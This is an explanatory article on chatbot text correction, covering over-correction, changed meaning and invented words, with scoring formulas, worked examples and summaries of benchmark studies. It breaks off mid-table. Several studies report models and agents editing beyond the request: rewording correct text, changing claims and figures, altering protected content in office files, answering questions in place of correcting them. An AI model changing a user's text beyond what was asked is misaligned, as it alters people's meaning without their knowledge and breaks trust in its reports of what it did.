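# How chatbots go wrong when correcting text: over-correction, changed meaning and invented words

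## What text correction is and how a chatbot does it

Text correction means fixing the spelling, grammar, punctuation and word choice in something a person has already written. Researchers who build software for it call their field grammatical error correction. Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2022) admit in their survey of the field, *Grammatical Error Correction*, that the name is a bit of a misnomer, because many of the errors, such as misspellings, have little to do with grammar.

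For a long time, people corrected text with spellcheckers and with specialized programs for language learners. Now many people paste their text into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude and ask it to fix the mistakes. A correction request asks the chatbot to remove the errors and change nothing else, unlike a request to improve or rewrite the text. To do this, the chatbot has to work out the intended text, meaning what the user meant to write, from what the user typed. This usually goes well, but sometimes the correction changes the meaning, partly because of how chatbots produce corrections.

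### Flagging words and writing the text again

Older checkers work on the existing text rather than writing it out again. A simple spellchecker looks up each word in a dictionary and flags any that are missing. Early grammar programs made one narrow decision at a time, such as whether "a", "the" or nothing belongs in front of a noun. Later programs, called taggers, attach an instruction, or tag, to every word. Bryant and colleagues give the example "After many years he still dream to become a super hero". A tagger puts a "keep" tag on seven of the eleven words, which leaves them unchanged. The other four tags add a comma after "years" and turn "dream to become" into "dreams of becoming".

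A chatbot usually corrects a text by writing the whole thing out again, including the parts that were fine, instead of tagging words with edits. The result is a new document, though to the user it looks like the old one with a few typos fixed.

The model underneath a chatbot reads and writes in tokens, which are often pieces of words. A common word may be a single token, while a rare or misspelled one takes several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, given everything that came before, then picks one and moves on to the next. (Since it builds words out of pieces, it can also build strings that are not words.) Coyne, Sakaguchi and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction*, wrote this down for correction. Let c be the instruction, x the user's sentence and y the corrected version, made of tokens w₁ to w_T.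 Then:

log p(y | c, x) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | c, x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

In this formula, the probability of the whole correction is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the instruction, the original and the output so far. There is no separate term for copying. The model keeps a word that was already right because it assigns that word a high probability based on the original.

A chatbot can make an unrequested change at any word. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model reproduces each correct word with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that a 500-word letter comes through unchanged is then 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so roughly four letters in ten would contain at least one unrequested change. As *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) explains, an ordinary language model also can't go back and fix a mistake once it has emitted a token, and can only add more text after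 it.

Diab's own experiment suggests that this rewriting only makes unrequested changes possible, and that their frequency depends heavily on what the model has learned to do. Diab trained a small model that edits a draft by moving a cursor, deleting and inserting, so unchanged text requires no output. If the draft needs no changes, the model outputs only "stop". Diab then trained an ordinary rewriting model of the same size on the same examples. The cursor model did better on a general editing benchmark and needed a third of the steps, but the rewriting model was better at both correcting grammar and leaving correct text alone. These models had 100 and 300 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot, so the result may not carry over.

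Bryant and colleagues report that the correctors of the 2010s built on statistical machine translation also tended to replace phrases with more frequent ones, even where the original was correct. They warn more generally that for correctors based on language models, "probability is not grammaticality". A model can mistake a rare word for an error because the word is improbable.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

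People also disagree about how much a correction should change. A minimal edit is the smallest change that makes a faulty passage correct. A fluency edit makes correct or corrected text read more smoothly. Bryant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a learner's sentence, "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience." The minimal correction puts "to" before "explain" and turns "part from" into "parts of". The fluent correction makes the same changes and also replaces "explain to you" with "tell you about".

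Once the minimal repairs are made, "explain to you" is grammatical, but a native speaker would more likely say "tell you about".

There are reasonable arguments for both conventions. *JFLEG* (2017), which introduced a widely used test set of fluency edits, argues that minimal edits artificially restrict the corrector and can leave a sentence that still sounds foreign. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, defend minimal edits for teaching, where the aim is to help learners revise their own errors while keeping what they meant. The two kinds of edit overlap, since a fluent correction has to include the minimal ones. In an analysis of *JFLEG*'s own corrections, 69% contained a minimal edit and only 25% a fluency edit, even though the writers had been told to fix awkward phrases too.

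The distinction matters for a chatbot because whether a change is helpful or wrong can depend on the request. Changing the wording to "tell you about" helps someone who asked for smoother prose, but if they asked only for the errors to be fixed, the chatbot has changed words that were already right.

### Five ways for a correction to fail

Here is a constructed sentence with three errors in it:

*The conty may close two libaries if costs rises.*

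Its author meant "county", so a good correction is "The county may close two libraries if costs rise." The table compares this with five bad corrections, which are also made-up examples and have one fault each.

| Failure | Output | Was the original right at that point? | Is the new wording made of real words? | Does the sentence still say the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-correction | The county may **shut** two libraries if costs rise. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
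| Wrong substitution | The **country** may close two libraries if costs rise. | No | Yes | No |
| Invented word | The county may close two **libriaries** if costs rise. | No | No | Probably, if the reader guesses |
| Added content | The county may close two libraries if costs rise **next year**. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meaning change | The county **will** close two libraries if costs rise. | Yes | Yes | No |

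Over-correction is a change to text that was already correct. A wrong substitution puts a real, plausible word where the user meant another. An invented word is a string the model offers as a correction that is neither an existing word nor one of the user's own names or terms. Added content is anything in the output that has no basis in the user's text. A meaning change is any difference in meaning between the text the user intended and the output.

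These categories describe different aspects of an edit, so one edit can belong to several of them. Changing "may" to "will" alters the meaning, and it is also an over-correction because "may" was already correct. Adding "next year" is added content, a meaning change and an over-correction. "Country" fixes a misspelling but attributes the decision to a national government instead of a local one. "Shut" is only an over-correction, which makes it the least harmful of the five edits.

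The question about the original is hard to answer because it depends on the intended text, which only the user knows for certain. For example, "conty" is one letter short of "county" and two short of "country", but a reader who has never heard of the author's county might well choose "country".

Real outputs overlap in this way. In 2023 Coyne and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a learner's sentence saying that driving is convenient because you carry more things in your own car "than travelling by car". GPT-4 fixed the grammar and changed the ending to "public transportation". That is probably what the writer had in mind, but the words appear nowhere in the original. The edit recovers the intended text if the guess is right, but adds content and changes the meaning if it is wrong. Another sentence gave even less indication of what the writer meant: "If the film doesn't arrive on time, it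 immediately." GPT-3.5 completed it so that the film "will be cancelled", and GPT-4 so that it "will be shown". These completions are nearly opposite, so at least one of them gave the sentence a meaning the writer didn't intend.

### Edits, references and scores

Researchers compare correctors by counting edits. They break both the model's output and a reference, which is a correct version of the text made by a human, into edits. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (Cotet, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2020) defines an edit as the minimal set of changed words that corrects one mistake. Researchers write each edit as a pair, such as [libaries → libraries].

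A program usually extracts the edits. The standard one for English is ERRANT, the "error annotation toolkit", which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) presented in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction*. ERRANT aligns the original with the corrected version by finding the series of insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps that turns one into the other with the lowest total penalty. Pairing related words carries a low penalty, so "rises" is matched with "rise" rather than an unrelated neighbour. Rules then label each edit as a missing, unnecessary or replaced item and sort it into one of 25 classes, such as spelling or verb tense.

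In a talk on the tool ERRANT, Bryant, Felice and Briscoe used the example "He only can look at the TV in the night", corrected to "He can only watch TV at night". This correction contains five edits: the order of "only can", the verb, the preposition and two deletions of "the". Human experts rated at least 95% of ERRANT's edits good or acceptable. The division into edits is still partly arbitrary, since a change from "has eating" to "was eaten" can count as one edit or two.

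Scoring is then a matter of matching. An edit in both the output and the reference is a true positive (TP). An edit only in the output is a false positive (FP), and one only in the reference is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of the model's edits that are right, and recall is the share of the needed edits that the model makes:

P = TP / (TP + FP)

R = TP / (TP + FN)

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

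If a model returns "The country may shut two libraries if costs rise," its output has four edits, while the reference has three. The edits "libraries" and "rise" match the reference, but "country" and "shut" do not, and the needed edit to "county" is missing. So TP = 2, FP = 2 and FN = 1, which gives a precision of 2/4 = 0.50, a recall of 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and an F0.5 of about 0.53. Writing "country" instead of "county" counts as both a false positive and a false negative.

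The 0.5 in the name means that precision has twice the weight of recall. If a text needs ten edits, a model that makes only five, all of them right, has P = 1 and R = 0.5. A second model that makes twenty edits, including all ten needed ones, has P = 0.5 and R = 1. With equal weights both would score 0.67, but under F0.5 the first model gets 0.83 and the second 0.56.

Bryant and colleagues explain in their survey that the field generally considers precise edits more important than catching every error. This seems right for anyone who asks for a correction. A missed error leaves the text no worse, but a false edit can put a new fault into a good sentence, and the user now believes it has been checked.

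Two correctors can have nearly the same F0.5 score and still differ in ways a user would notice immediately. Karpo and Chernodub tested Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model by December 2026, on 4,384 sentences, mostly from English learners. When simply asked to fix the errors, the model had a precision of 57.6%, a recall of 51.1% and an F0.5 of 56.2. When told to make only minimal edits, its precision rose to 70.2% and its recall fell to 30.7%, but its F0.5 barely changed, at 55.8.

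Precision also depends on how many errors the text contains, because unneeded edits make up a larger share of all edits when there are fewer errors to fix. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested Google's Gemma 2, a small model with nine billion parameters, on two sets of text. Its precision was 58.4% on learner writing and 29.4% on web text with few errors, while its recall was nearly the same on both.

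A bigger problem with these scores is that they treat all false positives alike. In the library sentence, "shut" and "will" each count as one false positive, although only "will" turns a possibility into a commitment. F0.5 therefore shows fairly well how often a model edits wrongly, but it is a poor guide to how much harm those edits do.

The other is that a sentence usually has more than one good correction. "If the cost rises" would also correct the library sentence, but a scorer with only "if costs rise" in its reference would mark it wrong. Some test sets offer several references and take the best match, which helps a little. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) checked how often ERRANT's scores agree with human preferences between two corrections. They agreed in 53.8% of cases when both corrections came from traditional correctors, and in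 39.8% when one came from a system that rewrites more freely.

Human ratings are also an imperfect way to judge corrections. In the study by Coyne and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 52.8 on the standard learner test, well below the 72.9 of an older specialised tagger, but crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's corrections. They rated corrections of 100 learner sentences from 0 to 10. The average ratings, which the study reports on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.79 for GPT-4, 0.71 for the human reference and 0.57 for the tagger. The raters liked fluent sentences and could not ask the writers what they meant. They gave GPT-4's "public transportation" 9 out of 10 and gave only 4 to the human correction, which kept the writer's own words.

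## How much a correction request allows the model to change

Whether GPT-4 was right to write "public transportation" depends on what the learner asked for, so anyone counting failures must first decide which changes a request allows.

### Required, permitted and protected

Wu and Wu (2026) offer a useful standard in *The Last Mile Is the File*, which introduced OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks in which an AI agent edits spreadsheets, slides and documents. For each task, they distinguish the changes the request requires, the changes it permits and the content that must stay the same.

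In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, while the official records imply 20,075,477. A chart in a slide deck and some written conclusions depend on the same figure, so they must be corrected too, but the raw records and the figures for other states must stay as they are. An agent under-edits if it corrects only the workbook, and over-edits if it also rewrites the raw records. For this reason, Wu and Wu reject the idea that the smallest edit is necessarily the best.

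The same idea works for prose. Let R be the changes a request requires, A all the changes it permits, and E the changes the model makes. A good correction satisfies:

R ⊆ E ⊆ A

In words, the model makes every required change (R) and no change outside the permitted set (A). For a correction request, A is only slightly larger than R. It might include settling on one spelling where the writer has used both "organise" and "organize", an unnecessary change that few would mind. A change counts as a failure here if it falls outside A, or if it fixes a real error but departs from the intended text.

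The smallest edit can be wrong in prose too. "I will defiantly be there on Friday" is grammatical, so the smallest edit is to change nothing, but the writer almost certainly meant "definitely".

Wu and Wu tested three commercial agents, WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, with results as of 26 September 2026. On the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change but failed eight because a hidden worksheet had become visible. WorkBuddy failed 33 of the 70 medium tasks. In eight of those it made all the required changes but also changed protected content, in eleven it left protected content alone but missed a required change, and in fourteen it both missed a required change and changed protected content. No agent fully passed any of the 50 hard tasks. All 49 sets of files Codex delivered for them failed the check that document text outside the request was unchanged.

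The checks were automatic and strict, and no independent reviewers judged whether the failed files were acceptable. One Codex chart failed because its figure was more exact than the rounded reference. The tasks were business updates, which are harder than fixing the grammar of a letter. Still, the results show that an agent can do everything a user asked for and also change something the user wanted to keep.

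An average score can easily hide unrelated changes. Wu and Wu took 50 correctly edited files and added one unrelated alteration to each, and the files still averaged 90 points out of 100. Wu and Wu therefore also report a strict result, under which a file passes only if it meets every requirement.

### What the AI companies and copyeditors aim for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. The current version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Another is care, which includes following relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

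*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that follows instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". When correcting text, the first would leave "defiantly" where the writer meant "definitely", because the sentence is grammatical. The second would fix the typos in a complaint and also make it politer, on the assumption that the writer would later be glad of the change.

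Mowshowitz also reports that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible readings and ask for clarification when needed. Under a separate principle, the model should "control and communicate side effects". OpenAI was probably thinking of agents that act on files and accounts, but an unrequested edit is also a side effect. In the October version, users can explicitly override this principle, so someone who is happy with a freer rewrite can say so.

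A chatbot can misread how much a request like "clean up my essay" allows it to change. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gave a similar example, of a user who asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and loses all the files.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models and plays a crucial role in training them. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue.

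Both companies admit that their models fall short of these aims. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The documents are therefore a guide to what should count as a failure, but only tests can show how often failures happen.

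Professional copyeditors make small, targeted edits and mark each one so that the author can reject it. When only the author can know the answer, they write a query, such as "Smith or Smyth? You have Smyth on page 3." A client who wants whole sentences rewritten normally asks for a heavier edit. If a chatbot is supposed to follow professional norms, this convention seems the obvious one for a correction request.

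A chatbot usually returns corrected text without marking its changes, so mentioning any edit that might alter the meaning is more important.

### An error with two possible repairs

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The four constructed cases below are harder. In each, the model can repair the text silently, repair it and say so, leave it alone, or ask the user.

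*Please close the account that are overdue.*

When a message about closing accounts pairs "account" with "are", a model can fix the grammar by changing "are" to "is", which means closing one account, or "account" to "accounts", which means closing several. Both repairs change one word, so a preference for minimal edits doesn't help the model choose. Leaving the sentence alone ignores the request, and the recipient still has to work out how many accounts to close.

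A rough calculation helps to choose among the other three responses. Suppose that a wrong guess costs 30 minutes to sort out if nobody catches it, that reading a note takes 0.1 minutes, and that answering a question takes one minute. Suppose also that a note lets the user catch nine wrong guesses out of ten. If p is the probability that the model's guess is right, the expected costs in minutes are:

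Repair silently: 30(1 − p)

Repair and say so: 0.1 + 3(1 − p)

Ask: 1

| Chance that the guess is right | Repair silently | Repair and say so | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | **0.03** | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 3.00 | **0.40** | 1.00 |
| 50% | 15.00 | 1.60 | **1.00** |

With these invented numbers, it is best for the model to correct an error silently when it is more than about 99.6% sure, add a note when it is between 70% and 99.6% sure, and ask when it is less than 70% sure. It should fix "libaries" without comment. If the message has already mentioned three overdue accounts, it should write "accounts" and add a note. If nothing else in the message shows which version the user meant, it should ask, or give both and let the user pick.

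The answer also depends on the stakes. If a wrong guess takes only one minute to sort out, asking is never the quickest option, and a chatbot that asked about every doubtful plural in a text message to a friend would be very annoying. Notes only help if people read them, and someone who gets a note about every comma will probably skip the one about the accounts.

### A factual mistake in a text sent for grammar

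*The Berlin Wall fell in 1987, and thousands of people was in the streets.*

The grammar needs one change, from "was" to "were". The date is also wrong, since the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, but it isn't clear whether the request covers correcting it.

A request to correct a text that says the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 may or may not allow the model to change the date to 1989, depending on why the date is wrong. If the writer knew the date and hit the wrong key, changing it only fixes a typo. If the writer believes the Wall fell in 1987, the intended text is itself false, and changing the date gives the writer a claim they never made. The wrong date may also be deliberate, for example if the sentence comes from a quiz or from a character in a novel who gets things wrong.

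Correcting the date without saying so would improve many texts, since most people don't want to publish a wrong one. But the writer wouldn't learn about the mistake and might repeat it elsewhere. If the model is wrong, it has put an error into a correct text, where someone who asked about grammar is unlikely to look for one. Leaving the date without comment stays within the request, but it withholds something the writer would almost certainly want to know. The model doesn't need to ask about the date first, because it can fix the verb whatever the answer is.

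Changing the date and saying so is defensible, but it seems better to correct "was", keep "1987", and note below the text that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, roughly as a copyeditor would query it. If the writer ignores the note, the date is no worse than before.

The model could change the electricity figure in OfficeEditBench because the user had asked for that number to change and had supplied records showing the correct value. Here, the model does not have permission to change the date, even with high confidence about it.

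### A deliberately rude sentence

*I ain't paying you clowns another peny, so stop calling.*

The only clear error is "peny". "Ain't" is non-standard but fits the rest of the sentence, and the writer evidently meant the insult "clowns". A model that returns "I will not be making any further payments, so please stop contacting me" has written a different message. Polishing often removes rudeness in this way.

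OpenAI's norms suggest that the model should keep the insult. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published before the October revision, says that if a user asks for a roast, the model should generally put that request above its default policy against abuse. Mowshowitz finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The cases aren't identical, since a roast is aimed at the user and this insult at someone else, though here the model would be correcting an insult rather than composing one.

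The passage that Mowshowitz quotes also mentions a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction "as a decision the user has already made". For this sentence, that means correcting "penny" without comment and leaving the rest, without asking whether the writer meant "clowns". If the message is going to a court or a landlord, the model could reasonably add one line about how it might come across.

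Non-standard grammar is harder to judge when nothing else in the sentence shows that it is deliberate. "She don't know nothing" is probably right in a song lyric, so the model should leave it alone. In a job application it is probably wrong, and the model should change it to "She doesn't know anything" and tell the user. If the sentence comes without context, a short question is worth asking because the right edit depends on the answer.

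### "Make this better"

Suppose a user pastes in this sentence with the instruction "make this better":

*We think the new schedule might reduce delays, but we haven't tested it yet.*

This is a request to improve the text, so A is much larger. The model can change the wording, order and length, and it would be a mistake to leave the sentence alone just because it contains no errors. The request is vague about R, because "better" could mean shorter, friendlier or more formal.

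But the model still shouldn't change the user's claims. It can write "The new schedule might reduce delays, though we have yet to test it", but the shorter, punchier "The new schedule will reduce delays" promises something the user doesn't know. WorkBuddy made a similar error in OfficeEditBench when asked to update a payment deadline. Its output gave the new 30-day term but dropped an existing condition that the invoice be compliant.

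For a short message, the model can reword the text without comment as long as it keeps the claims, since the user expects the wording to change. If it has cut a point or a qualification, it should say so. Asking first makes more sense for a long report, where a wrong guess about the audience could waste a lot of reading time. The model can also use earlier conversations to judge what the user wants. Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec lets the model adjust to a user's history, but without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of the current request. For example, a user who wanted a formal tone last week may not want one today.

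### The case for editing more freely

Many users would probably be happier with a broader edit than they asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a cover letter wants to get the job, and may not know that editors distinguish between correcting and rewriting. People writing in a second language often can't hear which correct sentences still sound odd, so they can't ask for help with them. Raters' preference for fluent corrections also suggests that users would welcome broader edits. OpenAI's warning about purely literal models applies here too, because a model that leaves a stilted paragraph alone when it could easily fix it is less helpful than it could be.

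This is a good argument for offering smoother wording, but a weaker one for adding it unasked. If the edit is too light, the user can see what is left and ask for more in one short message. An edit that is too heavy is harder to fix, because the user first has to find the changes by comparing the two versions line by line, which is the work most people wanted to avoid by asking for a correction. The raters' preference is also weak evidence here, because they weren't the writers.

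The people who gain most from letting a model edit freely are often the least able to check its changes. A fluent writer will probably notice that "may" has become "will", but a beginner may assume that the new word is just better English.

When a user asks only for corrections, the better default is to return the minimal correction and offer smoother versions of a few sentences underneath, for the user to take or ignore. If one of those versions also changes the meaning, a second-language writer may need the difference explained, ideally in a language they read well.

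## Over-correction: changing text that was already right

Over-correction means changing text that was already correct. It is easy to identify when a text has no errors, because every edit is an over-correction. It is harder to identify when a text has errors, because a model may fix an error differently from the reference correction. In the library sentence, for example, "if the cost rises" is also a valid correction.

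One way to tell a repair from an over-correction is to restore the user's words at one changed place and leave the rest of the output alone. If the text is still correct and still means what the user intended, the change was an over-correction. If an error comes back, the change was a repair, though possibly a bad one. For example, a model might change "The county may close two libraries if costs rises" to "The county may shut two libraries if the cost rises". Restoring "close" leaves a correct sentence, so "shut" was an over-correction. Restoring "costs" gives "if costs rises", so "the cost" was a repair. Changes that depend on each other have to be reversed together. If a model turns "gave her the book" into "gave the book to her", restoring only the word order would leave a stray "to".

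### ChatGPT and older correctors in 2023

The first tests of ChatGPT as a corrector found a lot of over-correction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT or Grammarly?*, compared the early 2023 version of ChatGPT with Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant, and GECToR, a research program that tags words with edits. They used 100 sentences from CoNLL-2014, a standard test set of writing by learners of English. They asked ChatGPT to "do grammatical error correction" and then typed in the sentences by hand. In Grammarly, they accepted only the suggestions about correctness, not those about clarity and style.

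Two annotators also went through the outputs for 20 of the sentences and counted three kinds of problem.

| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Errors missed (20 sentences) | Errors wrongly repaired (20 sentences) | Over-corrections (20 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 71.2 | 38.4 | 60.8 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Grammarly | 67.3 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 51.2 | 62.8 | 53.1 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

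ChatGPT found the most errors and also made by far the most unnecessary changes, about three for every two sentences. Its F0.5 score was closest to Grammarly's on the shortest third of sentences (60.0 against 62.1) and further behind on the middle third (50.7 against 65.9) and the longest third (53.0 against 61.4).

The count of 30 may include some valid repairs, because Wu and colleagues defined over-correction too broadly, as any modification beyond the changes in the reference. In one of their examples, a learner had written about looking for "more chances for the family to go exercise". ChatGPT changed "chances" to "opportunities", which is an over-correction, since "chances" was fine. It also changed "to go exercise" to "to exercise", where the human reference had "to do exercise". If "go exercise" was an error at all, ChatGPT's version is a valid repair and arguably the better one.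 Most of the 30 are probably not repairs like this, since the other two systems together had one over-correction under the same definition.

ChatGPT's rewording produced good English. When Wu and colleagues ran its output through Grammarly, the F0.5 score rose by only 0.5 points, while doing the same to GECToR's output raised recall by 16.5 points. They concluded that automatic scores seriously underestimated ChatGPT. That seems fair for someone who wants fluent English, but a grammatical text can still contain many changes the writer didn't ask for.

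Coyne and colleagues found the same split in two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and GPT-4 (the March 2023 version). Both scored far below a specialised tagger on a test of minimal edits. On *JFLEG*, which tests fluency edits, GPT-4 set a new record of 65.0, ahead of GPT-3.5 at 63.4 and the best earlier system in the comparison at 61.6. These are GLEU scores, which measure how many short runs of words an output shares with several human corrections.

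Part of this result comes from how Coyne and colleagues chose their instruction. They tried ten versions and kept the one that scored best on other sentences from *JFLEG*, so they had optimized for fluency before testing the models on minimal edits. "Make this sound more fluent" scored worst of the ten for both models, even on a fluency test. GPT-4 scored about 0.24 with it and 0.60 with the best instruction, which told it to fix all grammatical and spelling errors and to copy the sentence if there were none. Even human editors who were free to improve the style evidently changed much less than GPT-4 did when asked for fluency.

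Even when they edited heavily, the models sometimes missed real errors. One learner wrote "By the time up everyone should be gathered up in a certain place." GPT-4 shortened "gathered up" to "gathered" and added a comma, but left "By the time up" unchanged. The human editor understood it to mean "When the time is up".

### Are the references to blame?

The main objection to all these numbers is that they depend on a human answer key, which can be incomplete or wrong. *JFLEG* illustrates how much an incomplete key can matter. When Coyne and colleagues scored one human's corrections against those of three others, the human got 62.4, less than either GPT model, but that doesn't mean the human couldn't correct English.

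The answer key can also contain errors, and a model loses points for fixing them. In *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases by hand. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, another OpenAI model, correct 1,100 sentences from SIGHAN15, a common test of Chinese spelling correction. One sentence in the key said, roughly, that someone had slept "comparatively more" peacefully, using two comparison words where Chinese needs one. The model removed the extra word, which a strict comparison with the key would count as an over-correction.

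Human judges accepted 90.4% of the model's outputs on SIGHAN15. Zhang and colleagues then compiled 1,000 cleaner sentences, and the share of acceptable outputs rose to 96.1%. With a few worked examples in the instruction, the shares were 94.6% on SIGHAN15 and 98.3% on the cleaner sentences. Zhang and colleagues concluded that faults in the test text had caused many of the apparent over-corrections.

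This is good evidence that bad test text inflates the count, though it can't show by exactly how much, because the two sets contain different sentences. It is weaker evidence that models rarely over-correct, because the judges accepted any output that was grammatical and kept the meaning, even if the model had reworded parts that were fine. So the 96.1% includes outputs with harmless over-corrections.

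The same rule explains two results for English that seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues accepted 92.4% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's corrections on 500 sentences from CoNLL-2014, yet ChatGPT had made 30 over-corrections in 20 sentences from the same test set. Both results can be true if the model constantly reworded text but seldom changed its meaning.

Sometimes it did change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues report that when a sentence recommended "greens" to a vegetarian, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed the word to "vegetarian food". It also changed 2,000 journalists to 200, and answered about 40% of the questions it was supposed to correct. For example, instead of correcting a question about whether someone was free tomorrow, it replied that, as an AI language model, it was always available.

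Error-free test sets avoid the problem of alternative repairs, because every edit is unnecessary and nobody has to compare it with a list of approved corrections. However, the text must actually be free of errors. A model that never changes anything also gets a perfect result, so researchers need to check how many errors the same model finds in faulty text.

### Edits to clean paragraphs

In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from a Chinese university and the office-software company Kingsoft, ran such a test on Chinese professional writing. They wanted to test correcting language and facts together.

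To find natural errors, they first ran three commercial proofreading products over four million characters of text, half mostly from government websites and half mostly from online forums, and checked more than 16,000 of the suggestions by hand. The professional text averaged only 4.06 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters because editors had already checked it. The forum posts averaged 13.62, but they were informal, and often no authority could settle what was correct.

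So Kai and colleagues planted errors in good text instead. They collected paragraphs about current affairs, finance, law and medicine, and proofread them. A language model then inserted wrong words, bad punctuation and false facts, while human annotators wrote the grammatical errors, which the model was bad at producing. The researchers aimed for one language error per 150 characters and at most one factual error per paragraph. Some paragraphs contain only language errors, some only factual errors, some both and some neither.

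Next, Kai and colleagues ran models over the paragraphs and looked at any sensible edit that was missing from the answer key. The annotators either added the edit to the key or fixed the text itself. This gave them a chance to remove leftover mistakes that a model could spot, which bears directly on the objection about faulty test text.

The instructions were very strict. They asked for minimal edits, ruled out changes made only for fluency, and asked for an empty list if there were no errors. The models returned a list of corrections instead of writing out the whole paragraph, so every change was one they had proposed as a correction, not a copying mistake.

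The table gives the number of edits per 100 characters in the error-free paragraphs, where the right number is zero.

| Model | Instructions only | With web search, one correction pass | With web search, two correction passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

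With instructions alone, the four large models made between 0.33 and 0.46 unnecessary edits per 100 characters, or roughly one and a half to two in the dataset's average paragraph of 466 characters. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Qwen3-4B, the small model, made the fewest changes to clean text, but it also found only 30% of the language errors in faulty paragraphs, while GLM-4.7 found 66%. A version of the same small model trained specially for Chinese correction did worse on both counts, making 0.34 edits per 100 clean characters and finding 22% of the language errors.

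In the web-search tests, a model could look up as many as three claims before correcting the text. In the two-pass version, it corrected the language first and the facts afterwards. Kai and colleagues blame the extra edits on correcting twice, since the model starts the second pass with cleaner text and looks for more to change. That explanation fits Kimi-K2.5, whose over-correction rate more than doubled between one pass and two, but not DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B, which made nearly as many edits in one pass as in two. Perhaps the search results gave those two models more to change. Search isn't always harmful, though. GLM-4.7's over-correction rate fell to 0.15 when it worked as an agent and a program checked its edits.

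The models often justified their changes by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard". These are reasons for a stylistic edit, which the instructions had ruled out.

Some of the paragraphs probably contained real errors that the annotators missed. Kai and colleagues describe a grey area of rules that native speakers often overlook, such as one against the Chinese equivalent of "begin to start using". But missed errors can't explain much of the result. If all of GLM-4.7's edits had been justified, the "clean" text would have had 33 errors per 10,000 characters. That is eight times the confirmed rate in the published professional text, and two-thirds of the rate in the whole dataset after the researchers planted errors in it.

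### Why nearly clean text suffers most

Suppose that a text has e errors per 1,000 words, that a model fixes a share r of them, and that it also makes q unnecessary edits per 1,000 words, however many errors there are. Its precision is then:

P = re / (re + q)

Suppose also that a share h of the unnecessary edits puts a new fault into the text, and that the rest are harmless. The number of faults per 1,000 words after correction is:

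(1 − r)e + hq

Here are the results for a made-up model that fixes 80% of errors and makes three unnecessary edits per 1,000 words, a quarter of them harmful.

| Errors per 1,000 words before | Errors fixed | Unnecessary edits | Precision | Faults per 1,000 words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 3 | 93% | 10.75 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 73% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 21% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 0.75 |

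The model behaves the same in every row. A writer with 50 errors per 1,000 words gets a much better text and will hardly notice three odd changes. A writer with one error gets almost no benefit, and a text with no errors can only get worse. The break-even point is e = hq/r, or about 0.94 errors per 1,000 words with these numbers. Below that, the model adds more errors than it removes.

The calculation favors the model because it counts all faults equally, whether a missing comma or a changed dose of medicine. The share of harmful edits is also a guess. The break-rate gives a partial answer for texts that had no errors to begin with. It is the share of those texts that contain an error after correction, and researchers have measured it on dictated text.

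The other assumption is that a model makes unnecessary edits at the same rate in good and bad text. The results from Kai and colleagues suggest that this is roughly right. Multiplying GLM-4.7's edit rate by the share of its edits that were wrong gives the number of wrong edits per 100 characters:

| Paragraphs | Real errors per 100 characters | GLM-4.7's wrong edits per 100 characters | Precision |
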